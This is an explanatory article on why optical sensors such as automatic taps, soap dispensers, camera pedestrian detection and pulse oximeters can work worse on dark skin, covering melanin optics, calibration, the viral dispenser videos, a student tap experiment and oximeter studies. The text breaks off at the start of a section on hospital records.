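# Skin tone gaps in machines that sense people and act on them

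## Skin, light and machines that act on what they sense

Many household, medical and industrial machines use light to sense people and then act on the result. An automatic tap releases water when infrared light bounces back from a hand. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which stops a vehicle when a collision is imminent, often relies on a camera to detect pedestrians. A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, shines red and infrared light through the tissue to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and some ventilators use that estimate to adjust a patient's oxygen. Dark skin absorbs more light than pale skin, especially in the visible range, so these machines may sense some people less well than others. That can injure someone when the machine controls a brake, a saw or an oxygen valve.

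### From light to action

A gated action is a physical action that a machine takes or withholds depending on what it senses. The steps leading to it are much the same in a tap and a car. Light from an LED, a lamp or the sun strikes the skin. Some of it comes back, or passes through in the case of the oximeter, and a detector converts it into an electrical signal. The machine then compares the signal with a detection threshold, the level above which it treats something as detected. In a simple sensor, the threshold is a voltage. In a camera system, a trained model first turns the picture into a confidence score, and the threshold applies to that score.

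A miss is a failure to detect a person or hand that is there, and the miss rate is the share of people or hands missed. A false alarm is a detection when nothing relevant is there. The harm each one does depends on the action that the detection triggers. If a car's AEB system misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake and may hit them. If the system brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway, the driver behind may run into the car. At a tap, a miss sends someone to the next basin and a false alarm wastes a little water. An oximeter outputs a percentage instead of a yes or no, so its errors are readings that are too high or too low. A reading a few points too high can stay above the level at which a nurse or a ventilator would give the patient more oxygen.

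Engineers can trade misses for false alarms by moving the threshold. In *Is Facial Recognition Biased at Near-Infrared Spectrum As Well?*, Krishnan, Neas and Rattani (2022) plotted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected faces against the threshold for three face recognition models. The two curves crossed at a threshold of roughly 0.6 for two models and nearer 0.35 for the third. With thresholds set at those crossings, a score of 0.5 would pass in the third model and fail in the other two.

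The threshold also determines whether a difference in scores between skin tones matters. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023), which proposes standard product sheets for sensors with built-in models, includes a sheet for a small person-detecting camera. The sheet lists a confidence value about 10% lower for people with darker skin. It also describes a pin that switches on when the camera detects a person, so a device wired to that pin receives only a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.60, a 10% drop from 0.90 to 0.81 changes nothing, but a drop from 0.64 to about 0.58 means the camera misses the person. The people at risk are those already near the threshold because they are far away, badly lit or half hidden, and the sheet lists a further drop in performance of around 10% at three to five metres. The average difference in scores is therefore a poor guide to the difference in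 miss rates, which has to be measured at the threshold the product uses.

### What melanin does to light

Melanin is the main pigment that darkens skin. It sits in tiny packets called melanosomes in the epidermis, the skin's outer layer. Setchfield, Gorman and colleagues (2024) explain in their review, *Effect of skin color on optical properties*, that people of every skin colour have about the same number of pigment-making cells, but in darker skin those cells hold more melanosomes, which tend to be larger and more spread out. Light that returns from the deeper layers crosses the epidermis on the way in and on the way out, so melanin filters it twice.

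How strongly it filters depends on wavelength. Jacques (1998), in *Skin Optics*, gives a formula for the absorption inside an average melanosome, per centimetre of path:

absorption = 6.6 × 10¹¹ × (wavelength in nanometres)^−3.33

Doubling the wavelength cuts the absorption to about a tenth. The formula gives roughly 230 per centimetre for deep red light at 694 nanometres (nm) and 55 at 1,064 nm, in the near infrared, just beyond visible red. Jacques fitted it to experiments in which laser pulses made melanosomes burst, and offers it as an approximation because melanosomes vary widely in how much melanin they hold. Absorption in the epidermis also depends on how much of it the melanosomes fill. Jacques puts this at 1.3% to 6.3% in light-skinned adults, 11% to 16% in moderately pigmented adults and 18% to 43% in dark-skinned adults. Melanin can therefore differ by a factor of more than two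 among people with dark skin.

*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula to compute how strongly the whole epidermis absorbs an oximeter's red and infrared light. The table below lists its figures with a rough estimate of how much light remains after passing through the epidermis. The estimate uses the Beer–Lambert law, under which light fades exponentially with absorption times distance, and Jacques's assumption that light crosses a 0.06 mm thick epidermis twice.

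| Skin | Red light: absorption per mm | Red light: share surviving | Near infrared: absorption per mm | Near infrared: share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.72 | 92% | 0.24 | 97% |
| Medium | 4.20 | 60% | 1.31 | 85% |
| Dark | 8.24 | 37% | 2.59 | 73% |

Dark epidermis absorbs about eleven times as strongly as fair epidermis in both bands. The difference matters less in the near infrared, where absorption is so much lower overall that most of the light gets through dark skin too. The estimate leaves out scattering and light that reflects off the skin's surface without reaching melanin, so real gaps in the returned signal should be smaller than the table suggests.

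Measurements on living people show a smaller and much less consistent difference. Setchfield and colleagues pooled the published data and found absorption between about 6% and 74% higher in dark skin than in light skin over the range from 400 to 1,000 nm. Much of the gap between these figures and the elevenfold one is probably because the measurements include the deeper skin, where blood and water do most of the absorbing, as well as the epidermis. Sparse data must explain some of the rest. The absorption figures for the darkest skin came from three papers and 12 people. One of those papers has no values for dark skin between 500 and 600 nm because the skin absorbed too much light for the method to work. The smallest difference in the pooled data was also at 440 nm, in blue light, where melanin should have one of its strongest effects. The finding that dark skin absorbs more light is secure,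 but the exact percentages are too uncertain to design a product around.

At longer wavelengths, water replaces melanin as the main absorber. Jacquez, Huss and colleagues (1955) reported the classic measurement, made at a US Army laboratory, in *The Spectral Reflectance of Human Skin in the Region 0.7-2.6 μ*. They had 18 people (12 White, four Black and two of Japanese descent) hold a forearm against a light-collecting sphere. Above 1,200 nm, the participants' reflectance curves were practically identical and followed the absorption bands of water. Appreciable differences linked to pigmentation appeared only below about 1,000 nm.

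Eighteen people is a small sample, but later work agrees and places the change at a slightly shorter wavelength. Piazena, Meffert and Uebelhack (2017) found that reflected and transmitted light depended significantly on melanin and haemoglobin up to about 900 nm. In *Customizable Presentation Attack Detection for Improved Resilience of Biometric Applications*, Scheer, Rohde and colleagues (2024) show curves for six skin types that spread widely in visible light and come together above roughly the same wavelength.

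This is a problem for anyone building a cheap sensor, because ordinary silicon detectors are sensitive enough only below 1,000 nm, as Scheer and colleagues note. Their institute has used indium gallium arsenide detectors, which respond from about 900 to 1,700 nm, to recognise skin of any colour, including in a prototype that guarded a table saw. But cameras built on that material are expensive and have low resolution. Many proximity sensors instead work between 850 and 950 nm, where skin tone has much less effect but may still have some.

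The best reference spectra do not fully settle how much remains. *Reference Data Set of Human Skin Reflectance* (Cooksey, Allen and Tsai, 2017) contains 100 spectra from 250 to 2,500 nm, measured at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each is the average of three scans of a patch on the inner right forearm, with an instrument uncertainty of about half a percentage point of reflectance. NIST recruited the volunteers by flyer and email and did not select them by age, gender or ethnicity, so the set may include few people with very dark skin. Cooksey and colleagues expect skin reflectance to vary at least as much in the population as in their sample. The inner forearm also gets little sun, and on many people it is paler than the face or the back of the hand.

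*The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSa)* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection, with 15,256 records from 2,113 people in eight countries. The spectra stop at 740 nm, which leaves out nearly all of the near infrared, and the collection has no measurements of Africans living in Africa.

### Physics, calibration and training data

A machine can work worse on dark skin because of physics, calibration or training data, and each cause needs a different remedy. According to Scientific American, Achuta Kadambi, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly distinguishes three kinds of bias in medical devices: physical bias in the device's mechanics, computational bias in its software or data, and interpretation bias in how the clinician reads the result.

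*Gesture Recognition using Reflected Visible and Infrared Light Wave Signals* (2020) states that, for hand sensors at a fixed lamp power, higher reflectance gives a stronger returned signal. The signal also falls with the square of the distance, so a dark hand, which reflects less light, must be closer to trigger the sensor. The near-infrared columns above imply that a dark hand returns about three quarters as much light as a pale one. At that ratio, a sensor that triggers at 10 cm for the pale hand would trigger at about 8.7 cm for the dark one. With the red-light figures, the distance shrinks to about 6.4 cm. A user would hardly notice the near-infrared difference at a well-adjusted sensor, but at one already working at the edge of its range, it could determine whether the sensor responds at all.

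A weaker signal is also more easily lost in noise. *Diverse R-PPG* (2020) examines this problem in cameras that read the pulse from tiny changes in facial colour. Melanin dims the pulse signal and the steady skin brightness beneath it by the same factor, so the ratio between the two does not depend on skin tone. But the camera's own noise does not dim with them. According to this analysis, the larger errors on dark skin come from the imaging hardware and could shrink with more light or a less noisy sensor.

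Pecchia (2024), in *Exploring how melanin influences clinical oxygen measurements*, reports a similar result from an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers placed a near-infrared probe on the foreheads of 35 healthy people, measured their melanin with an instrument, and found that melanin significantly affected the signal-to-noise ratio.

Some sensors avoid most of the problem by timing light instead of measuring its brightness. *Improved Proximity, Contact, and Force Sensing via Optimization of Elastomer-Air Interface Geometry* (2018) compares the two designs. A conventional proximity sensor infers distance from brightness, so the colour and finish of the target cause large errors. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return, which depends only on distance as long as enough light returns for the sensor to detect.

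Calibration means fitting a machine's settings to known cases before it goes on sale. A designer who sets a proximity threshold by waving a pale hand over the sensor has calibrated it for pale hands, even if a dark hand's signal would easily have met a lower threshold. Camera makers made the same kind of choice earlier. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021) notes that they have optimised cameras for lighter skin, and that faces in photographs from Western and East Asian countries tend to fall in the middle of the brightness range, where a camera can record both lighter and darker detail. Oximeter makers fit their devices to readings from healthy volunteers, and Al-Halawani and colleagues suspect that those volunteers have not covered all skin tones evenly. Where calibration is the only problem, it is the cheapest kind to fix because the hardware can stay as it is.

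Training data matters only where a model has learned from examples. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error across all the examples. If few of them show dark-skinned people, mistakes on those people barely affect the total, so it can be low even when the model does badly for them. More examples of dark-skinned people should help, but they cannot restore detail that an underexposed image never recorded.

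In practice, the sources of the gap are hard to separate. Krishnan and colleagues trained their face recognition models on nearly equal numbers of near-infrared images of Black and White men and women, which should have removed both the imbalance in the data and most of the effect of melanin. They conclude that performance was equitable, but all three models separated matching from non-matching faces better for White subjects. They attribute this to sensor quality, and they may be right, because every Black subject came from one image collection and every White subject from another with far higher resolution. With this design, the effects of differences between cameras cannot be separated from those of differences between people, so the study is weak evidence that near-infrared imaging closes the gap.

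The table shows where each source can enter. The entries for thermal, radar and capacitive sensors are based on how those sensors work, not on test results.

| Sensor | Less signal returning | Calibration on light skin | Few dark-skinned training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Yes, most of all in dim light | Yes, through exposure and contrast settings | Yes |
| Near-infrared sensor that measures brightness | Yes, fading towards 900 nm and beyond | Yes, through a fixed threshold | Only if a learned model reads the signal |
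| Lidar and other time-of-flight sensors | Mainly at long range, where little light returns | Slight, since distance comes from timing | Possible if a model interprets the result |
| Thermal camera | No: it picks up heat that skin of any colour gives off | Unlikely | Indirectly, through hair or clothing |
| Radar | None expected: radio waves are far too long for pigment to matter | Unlikely | Indirectly, through build or clothing |
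| Capacitive sensor | No: it responds to the body's effect on an electric field | Unlikely | Rarely relevant, as most use a plain threshold |

Lidar maps its surroundings with laser pulses. Car makers commonly use lasers at 905 nm, near the edge of the range where melanin affects reflection, or at 1,550 nm, where skin of every colour reflects about equally, though rather poorly because it contains water. Changing the sensor can also reduce accuracy in other ways. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* suggests that skin type may matter less between 700 and 1,000 nm, but haemoglobin also absorbs less there, so the pulse signal is weaker for everybody.

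### Putting a number on skin tone

Measuring a skin tone gap requires a way to classify how dark a person's skin is. The most common tool is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the American dermatologist Thomas B. Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for diseases such as psoriasis. It sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to the sun: type I always burns and never tans, type III sometimes burns mildly and tans gradually, and type VI never burns. Engineers and regulators have since used it as a colour scale. Setchfield and colleagues describe it as unreliable for darker skin and point out that it does not measure the amount of melanin, yet dermatologists still treat it as the standard.

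The Monk Skin Tone scale is a chart of ten shades, from very light to very dark, that a person matches to skin by eye. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it, and Google released it in 2022 for testing products such as image search. The shades describe how skin looks rather than how easily it sunburns, which suits cameras, but the match still depends on the rater and the lighting.

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the rater with an instrument. A spectrophotometer or colorimeter pressed against the skin supplies its own light and reports colour in a standard system called CIELAB, in which L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The angle, in degrees, is

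ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

A patch of skin with L* = 40 and b* = 15 has an ITA of about −34°, the arctangent of −10/15. A lighter patch with L* = 70 and the same b* has an ITA of about 53°. A lower angle means darker skin, and a common grouping calls skin above 55° very light and skin below −30° dark. ITA is the most repeatable of the three measures, but it describes one patch of skin in visible light. The palm under a tap and the nail bed under an oximeter can be much lighter than the forearm or forehead where someone took the reading.

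Many studies use none of these and record race instead, which is a poor substitute because skin tone varies so much within any racial group. In 1955, Jacquez and colleagues printed curves for two Black men, one very lightly pigmented and the other extremely dark, and their White subjects ranged from very blond to very dark-complexioned. Sunlight also changes a person's skin tone over a season, and recording race misses this. Sossena Wood, a biomedical engineer on the Carnegie Mellon study, told Pecchia that "Race or ethnicity is not enough of a categorization" for such measurements. Al-Halawani and colleagues reviewed some thirty oximeter studies and found only one that measured pigment with a spectrophotometer.

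Sorting people by race puts some light-skinned people in the "dark" group and some dark-skinned people in the "light" one, which usually makes an optical gap look smaller than it is. It can also introduce differences unrelated to light, such as how ill patients were when they reached hospital. Race is still useful for showing which communities are harmed, and for millions of past patients it is the only clue to skin tone in the record.

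## Automatic taps and soap dispensers

Automatic taps and soap dispensers are the simplest machines with a reported skin tone gap. They are also the best known, because two videos of dispensers spread widely online in 2015 and 2017. There is little evidence of the gap beyond these videos and one student experiment with printed cards.

### From LED pulse to open valve

Most of these devices use active infrared sensing. An LED near the spout sends out short pulses of near-infrared light, and a hand reflects part of each pulse back to a detector. If the resulting voltage passes the detection threshold, a control signal opens an electrically operated valve, according to a US patent on sensor calibration hosted on USPTO.report. In a soap dispenser, the signal starts a pump instead. Burglar alarms often use passive infrared sensors, which detect body heat instead of reflected light.

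Designers limit the LED's power or the receiver's sensitivity so that the sink and the washroom walls do not trigger the tap, according to a tap patent on file at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office. The threshold has to be above the signal from an empty basin and below the signal from a hand.

*Sensing Device*, a patent from the dispenser maker Gojo Industries that the European Patent Office published in 2023, describes thresholds of only about 0.5 to 5 millivolts (mV) for detecting a hand. In one example, the threshold is 2 mV, and the dispenser does not respond because dirt on the sensor weakens the signal from a hand to 1.2 mV.

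An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what skin tone could do. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 mV, one hand reflects 60% of the infrared light that reaches it and a darker hand reflects 45%. At 10 cm the paler hand produces 4.0 mV, so the darker one produces 3.0 mV. Under the inverse-square rule introduced earlier,

signal = 4.0 mV × (reflectance / 0.60) × (10 cm / distance)²

The signal drops to 2.0 mV at 14.1 cm for the paler hand and 12.2 cm for the darker one. The darker hand has to be about 13% closer, as in the earlier estimate, because range varies with the square root of reflectance and √(0.45/0.60) is about 0.87. This model assumes that the hand catches the whole beam. If the beam spreads wider than the hand, the signal fades faster with distance and the difference in range shrinks to about 7%. The chip maker ams OSRAM notes in *Proximity Sensing* that the signal also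 depends on the target's size and angle, so how someone holds their hand could easily matter as much as its colour.

At 10 cm, this tap works for both people, but sensors drift and get dirty. Silicon Labs warns in the data sheet for one of its proximity chips that the threshold may drift by around 20% or more with temperature, supply voltage and the ageing of the LED. Suppose the threshold rises to 2.4 mV and grime on the window blocks a third of the light. The paler hand now produces 2.7 mV and the darker one 2.0 mV, so the tap runs only for the person with the paler hand, and a little more grime would stop it running for either person.

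Skin tone therefore matters only when the sensor's threshold falls between the signals from a dark hand and a pale one, which happens in a badly set or worn unit. Most taps could work for everyone while a few fail the same dark-skinned person every time. The gap between the signals would be wider with visible light. Silicon Labs recommends infrared LEDs for its chip but suggests that visible red ones can be useful in hand washers and paper towel dispensers. By the rough estimate given earlier, a dark hand would have to be more than a third closer than a pale hand to trigger a sensor that uses red light.

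### The dispenser videos

In September 2015, two friends attending the Dragon Con convention in Atlanta uploaded a 26-second video called "Whites Only?" to YouTube. In it, a soap dispenser at their hotel gives soap to a white man but not to his Black friend. The video had more than 1.7 million views when The News Minute published *'Racist' soap dispenser?*. The video's narrator, T.J. Fitzpatrick (not the dermatologist who devised the skin scale), told Mic for *The Reason This "Racist Soap Dispenser" Doesn't Work on Black Skin* (2015) that he had tried all the dispensers in the washroom, perhaps ten, and none had worked for him.

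Mic also asked Richard Whitney, vice-president of product at the technology company Particle, who explained that a surface that absorbs too much of the infrared light will never trigger the sensor. But Whitney doubted this had happened in Atlanta, because the two men's palms differed very little in colour and a sensor that could not cope with such a small difference would have had many other problems. He thought the sensor might respond only at certain angles, or that Fitzpatrick might have held less of his hand in view. Whitney added that he had "pasty white skin" and regularly had to flail at automatic taps.

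The point about palms makes skin tone a less likely cause but does not rule it out, because even a small difference can matter if the sensor's threshold falls within it. If Fitzpatrick's count is right, ten unrelated faults are also unlikely. The dispensers probably had something in common, such as being the same model with the same low setting, or he held his hand the same way each time.

The 2017 video is better evidence because it includes a rough control. Chukwuemeka Afigbo posted the 45-second video on Twitter that August, and NDTV's *Viral video of racist soap dispenser sparks debate on Twitter* (2017) describes it. A light-skinned man puts his hand under a dispenser and gets soap. A darker-skinned man tries and gets none. He then lays a white paper towel over his hand, and soap comes out onto the towel.

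The dispenser's response to the towel shows that it had soap and power and could detect something held in roughly that place. The comparison does not completely isolate colour, because a towel is also larger and flatter than a hand and may have been closer to the sensor. Repeated tries at a marked height, with the two men taking turns, would have been more convincing.

A video can prove that one dispenser, on one occasion, responded to a pale hand and not to a dark one. Even many videos can't establish a miss rate, because people film the dispensers that fail and have no reason to film those that work. Luna Danielle, in *Not me thinking automatic sinks are just constantly defective*, reports on a TikTok in which the tap at a Black woman's workplace does not respond to her hand but turns on for a white paper towel.

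### An experiment with printed cards

The only controlled test of a tap was a student project at the British Columbia Institute of Technology. Ren and Heacock (2022), in *Sensitivity of Infrared Sensor Faucet on Different Skin Colours*, had a print shop match cards to the six colours of a Fitzpatrick chart and cut them into identical hand shapes. Ren covered her own hand with a card and reached towards a Sloan EAF-150 tap in a campus washroom, always from the same spot and at about the same angle. A classmate timed how long the water took to start. They ran 30 trials for each shade, 180 in all.

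With the darkest cards, the tap dispensed water in only 5 of 30 trials, a miss rate of 83%. Ren and Heacock mention no such failures for the other shades. The tap also took longer to respond as the cards got darker, although response times for the middle shades, types 3 to 5, did not differ significantly.

A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. Ren presented all the cards in order from lightest to darkest, so anything that changed during the session, such as splashes on the sensor or a weakening battery, would have affected the darkest cards most. Gradual drift does not easily explain why the failures were concentrated in the last shade, but shuffling the cards would have shown whether it was the cause. The classmate with the stopwatch knew the study's purpose, which could have shifted the reaction times by fractions of a second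 but could not have stopped the water. Ren also knew which card she was holding, and small differences in how she held it could have affected the results.

Ren and Heacock also don't report the tap's range setting. According to Berls' *Repair Parts and Maintenance Guide*, a supplier's copy of Sloan's instructions, the EAF-150 has eight range settings and is set to 6 at the factory. Setting 8 is the longest range, except on units with the original electronics, where the scale is reversed and 8 is the shortest. The washroom tap could have been on any setting, and the study included only one tap, so there is no way to know whether its result was typical.

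The most serious problem is the ink, because the print shop matched the cards to skin colours by visible light, but the tap uses near infrared, where printed colours can behave quite differently. Bugnon, Brichon and Hersch (2007), in *Model-Based Deduction of CMYK Surface Coverages from Visible and Infrared Spectral Measurements*, measured 750 colours from an offset press. Of the four inks, only the black absorbed light between 730 and 1,100 nm. By their model, a dark patch made with cyan, magenta and yellow could contain anywhere from 0 to 75% black ink without a noticeable difference to the eye. Two cards of the same dark brown could therefore reflect very different amounts of near infrared, depending on how the printer mixed the colour.

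Printers often replace some of the coloured ink in dark shades with black, so the darkest cards probably contained the most black ink and may have absorbed much more infrared light than any real hand. In the first example above, a card that reflected only 10% of the infrared would have a range of just 5.8 cm, compared with 12.2 cm for the darker hand. The size of the error is unknown because the print shop may not have used offset inks and nobody measured the cards in the near infrared. The tap responded poorly to one dark printed material, but the 83% is not a miss rate for people with dark skin.

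### No published trial on real hands

Ren and Heacock found no earlier study of tap sensors and skin shade, and no trial on real hands appears to have been published since. They considered recruiting volunteers but lacked the time and money, and they thought it would be disrespectful to sort people by skin colour without clinical training themselves.

Volunteers can classify their own skin tone, however, as they did in a test of the person-detecting camera in *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*. Forty people at Harvard University picked their own shade on the Monk scale and stood at three marked distances from three identical sensors, under several levels of light. Only 13.2% of them, about five people, were in the darkest group, which is too few to draw strong conclusions about that group. A similar test of taps would need little more than a washroom and volunteers with a wider range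 of skin tones.

*Does Technology Have Race?* by Hankerson and colleagues (2016) is the most cited paper on this subject. As Ren and Heacock summarise it, it argues that manufacturers have known about the problem since the 1990s and let installers adjust a tap's range but not its sensitivity to darker skin, although taps sold in India are set for darker skin. But in a sensor that measures brightness, a longer range setting also makes the tap more sensitive, which helps it detect dark hands. Installers may have no instruction to use the setting for that purpose. If the claim about India is right, manufacturers already know how to close the gap by calibration.

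European rules do not require manufacturers to check whether their sensors work across skin tones. CEN's *Sanitary tapware* (2024), the European standard for electronic taps, sets out tests for leaks, noise, endurance and electrical safety, but its contents list has no test of skin tone or hand reflectance. To check a tap's functions, testers need only try each one declared in the manufacturer's instructions twice and confirm that it works, so a tap could pass even if the same light-skinned person made both tries.

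### Fixes and their costs

The cheapest fix is to raise the gain, which amplifies the returning signal. In the example, raising it by a third would give the darker hand the signal that the paler one had before. It would also raise the signal from the basin by a third. If an empty basin returns 1.0 mV, the signal would rise to 1.3 mV and stay below the 2.0 mV threshold. A shiny basin that returns 1.6 mV would reach 2.1 mV, and the tap would run with nobody there. But false alarms do so little harm here that manufacturers can accept a few more of them to prevent misses.

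Self-calibration usually adapts the sensor to the basin rather than to users' hands. Sloan's manual for another of its taps, the EBF-187, tells installers to keep everything out of the sensor's range while it calibrates. In the Gojo patent, if the sensor detects something continuously for, say, 10 to 60 seconds, the dispenser treats it as dirt and lowers its threshold or strengthens its light. That might happen to help it detect dark skin. But the sensor doesn't detect a hand that never passes the threshold, so misses alone would never start the correction.

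Installation checks can also hide the problem. According to the guide at Berls, the installer starts up an EAF-150 by holding either a hand or the printed instructions an inch or two from the sensor. The dispenser in Afigbo's video would probably have passed the same check if the installer had used a sheet of paper.

Other sensors measure distance instead of brightness. The tap maker HANSA acknowledges that skin colour can make ordinary infrared sensing imprecise and that dark surfaces can delay detection. It sells taps with position-sensitive detectors, which calculate distance from where the reflected light lands on them, and says they are ten times as accurate. STMicroelectronics (2016) says the colour and reflectivity of the target do not affect its VL53L0X time-of-flight sensor, which measures distances of up to two metres. Both companies are describing their own products, but a hand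 at 10 cm should return enough light for either method to work.

Sensors that use sound or electric fields are unaffected by skin colour but have other problems. Ultrasonic sensors detect an echo from the hand. In *Development of a Novel Design and Subsequent Fabrication of an Automated Touchless Hand Sanitizer Dispenser*, researchers compared an ultrasonic dispenser with their own light-based design at a crowded bus station in Bangladesh. Noise sometimes set off the ultrasonic one when nobody was there. In *Capacitance Based Bathroom Sensors* (2023), students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed capacitive sensing, which detects a hand when it disturbs an electric field. Water disturbs the field too, so a capacitive tap has to distinguish a hand from a splash.

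### What a miss costs

The harm is mostly to hygiene and dignity. A writer for Fargo Inc. describes struggling for more than ten seconds with soap already on his hands because none of the washroom's taps detected them, though every tap worked for his colleagues. Fitzpatrick told Mic that he found his experience funny, but his video attracted openly racist comments. Ren and Heacock argue that people whom the sensors miss may wash less and catch more infections. This is plausible, but they did not measure handwashing or infection rates.

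Failures matter more in hospitals, where a sanitiser dispenser protects patients as well as the person using it. Gojo's patent cites the infections that patients catch during their stay and states that malfunctioning dispensers can discourage staff from cleaning their hands. A dispenser that often failed to detect a nurse's hands could increase the risk of infection, but a manual pump beside it would remove most of the added risk.

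## Pulse oximeters and missed low oxygen

The skin tone gap is far better documented in pulse oximeters than in automatic taps. Researchers have compared oximeter readings with blood samples from more than 200,000 people, and most studies find that the devices read slightly too high on dark skin. The average error is only about one percentage point, but it can hide low oxygen in patients whose readings are close to the treatment threshold. Much of the evidence comes from hospital records that list race instead of skin tone, so estimates of the gap vary.

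### From two colours of light to a percentage

Haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red, carries oxygen through the body. The share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen is the blood's oxygen saturation, which is usually above 95% in healthy people. Staff can measure it directly by taking blood from an artery and analysing it in a co-oximeter, which gives a value called the SaO2. A pulse oximeter estimates the same percentage through the skin, giving a value called the SpO2.

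Pulse oximetry works because haemoglobin changes colour as it gives up oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs red light (660 nm) about ten times as strongly as haemoglobin with oxygen, but near-infrared light (940 nm) only just over half as strongly, according to the figures Narayana Swamy, Liu and colleagues used in a 2024 simulation of a finger. Blood that is low in oxygen therefore dims red light more and infrared light less.

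Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, and an oximeter has to separate their effect from that of the arteries. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi presented the solution in 1974, according to Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024), in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the light reaching the detector dips and recovers with the pulse, while the light lost to everything else stays roughly steady. For each colour, the oximeter divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get the ratio of ratios, R:

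R = (AC red / DC red) ÷ (AC infrared / DC infrared)

Al-Halawani and colleagues derive the link between R and oxygen from the Beer–Lambert law. For either colour, AC/DC depends on how strongly the arterial blood absorbs that colour, how much extra blood the heartbeat pushes in and how far the light travels. The extra blood is the same for both colours, so it cancels:

R = (red absorption of blood × red path length) ÷ (infrared absorption of blood × infrared path length)

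The absorption of blood is the average of the absorption of haemoglobin with and without oxygen, weighted by the saturation. With the figures from the finger simulation and equal path lengths, R is 0.34 at a saturation of 97% and 0.525 at 90%, so a higher R means less oxygen.

Light scatters in a real finger, and nobody knows the two path lengths exactly. Manufacturers therefore find the relationship by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe gas containing less and less oxygen while researchers record R and measure the oxygen in samples of their arterial blood. The manufacturer fits a curve to these paired measurements and stores it in the oximeter as a look-up table. Each type of device needs its own curve. The oximeter then uses the table to convert every patient's R into a reading, which is correct only if the patient's finger affects light in the same way as the volunteers' fingers did.

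In the ideal formula, melanin does not affect the reading. It dims the pulsing and steady parts of each signal by the same factor, as it does in cameras that read a pulse from the face, so a pulse that is 2% of the steady signal stays at 2%. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the traditional reason for believing that skin colour does not affect oximeter readings.

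But the cancellation has to be nearly perfect. With the same absorption figures, a 5% drop in R raises the reading from 90% to 91%. An effect that small is hard to rule out, and researchers have proposed two main ways melanin could cause it.

### Why melanin may not cancel out

One explanation is that the formula assumes a single wavelength for each colour, but an LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically about 30 nm wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the red band more than the longer ones, so the light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at these longer wavelengths. The red pulse therefore looks weaker than it should, so R falls and the oxygen reading rises.

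*Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) tested this in a simulation. The curve linking R to saturation shifted with the amount of melanin when the light came from LEDs that emit a broad band of wavelengths, but not when it came from laser diodes, which emit almost a single wavelength. The model treated melanin as a filter on the surface of a slab of tissue, so it left out any change in how the epidermis scatters light.

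Tests on people give this explanation some support. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a pilot study in which LED oximeters showed a bias linked to skin pigment and a laser oximeter did not. The title is too strong for a pilot, especially as readings from people varied far more than those from a laboratory test with nail polish. But if larger trials confirm the result, manufacturers could reduce the gap by changing the light source.

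The other explanation is that dark skin may change the light's path, because melanosomes scatter light as well as absorbing it. Al-Halawani and colleagues point out that the look-up table depends on the ratio of red to infrared path lengths being the same in everyone. If dark skin shortened the red path by 5% relative to the infrared one, R would fall by 5% and produce the one-point error calculated above.

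Narayana Swamy and colleagues simulated this with a model finger made of epidermis, dermis, two arteries and bone. They set melanin at 5% of the epidermis for light skin and 25% for dark skin, then traced 50 million packets of light in each run. When the light source and detector were on the same side of the finger (reflection mode), the curves for light and dark skin differed, but the difference shrank as the distance between source and detector increased. When they were on opposite sides (transmission mode), skin tone did not change the curve.

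This is a problem for the explanation, because the ordinary fingertip clip works by transmission. The same group had tested commercial oximeters on a laboratory bench, using filters that imitated melanin, and none of them read too high. But the simulation used a single wavelength for each colour, so it could not have shown an effect of LED bandwidth.

An experiment on pigs is the most direct evidence that pigment itself can affect the measurement. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, 2025) used Hampshire pigs, which have patches of pigmented skin next to unpigmented skin. They attached a sensor to each kind of patch, changed the pig's air supply to bring its oxygen saturation down from 100% to about 70%, and took around ten arterial blood samples as it fell. Both sensors measured the same animal's blood at the same moment,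 so differences in illness or medical care could not explain a gap between their readings.

As the oxygen fell, R rose less steeply in the pigmented skin because the red pulse responded less to the loss of oxygen, while the infrared pulse was largely unaffected. An oximeter calibrated on unpigmented skin would read too high on pigmented skin, and the error would grow as the patient's oxygen fell. Laboratory tests by Bickler and colleagues (2005) had found this pattern in people. In their dark-skinned volunteers, the average overestimate was 0.2 points at saturations of 90% to 100%, 0.9 points at 80% to 90% and 2.0 points at 70% to 80%.

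The pig study was very small, with 12 usable recordings that gave six comparisons between pigmented and unpigmented skin, all from two animals. The LEDs were equally bright on both kinds of skin, so the pigmented patches gave a weaker signal that noise could distort more easily. The sensors also used LEDs in reflection mode, where either explanation could account for the result, and the cause of the error in fingertip clips is still unsettled.

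### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

Doctors had reported errors on dark skin since the 1980s, but the problem drew wide attention only in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used two sets of hospital records to pair oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. The first set had 10,789 pairs from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital from January to July 2020. The second had 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

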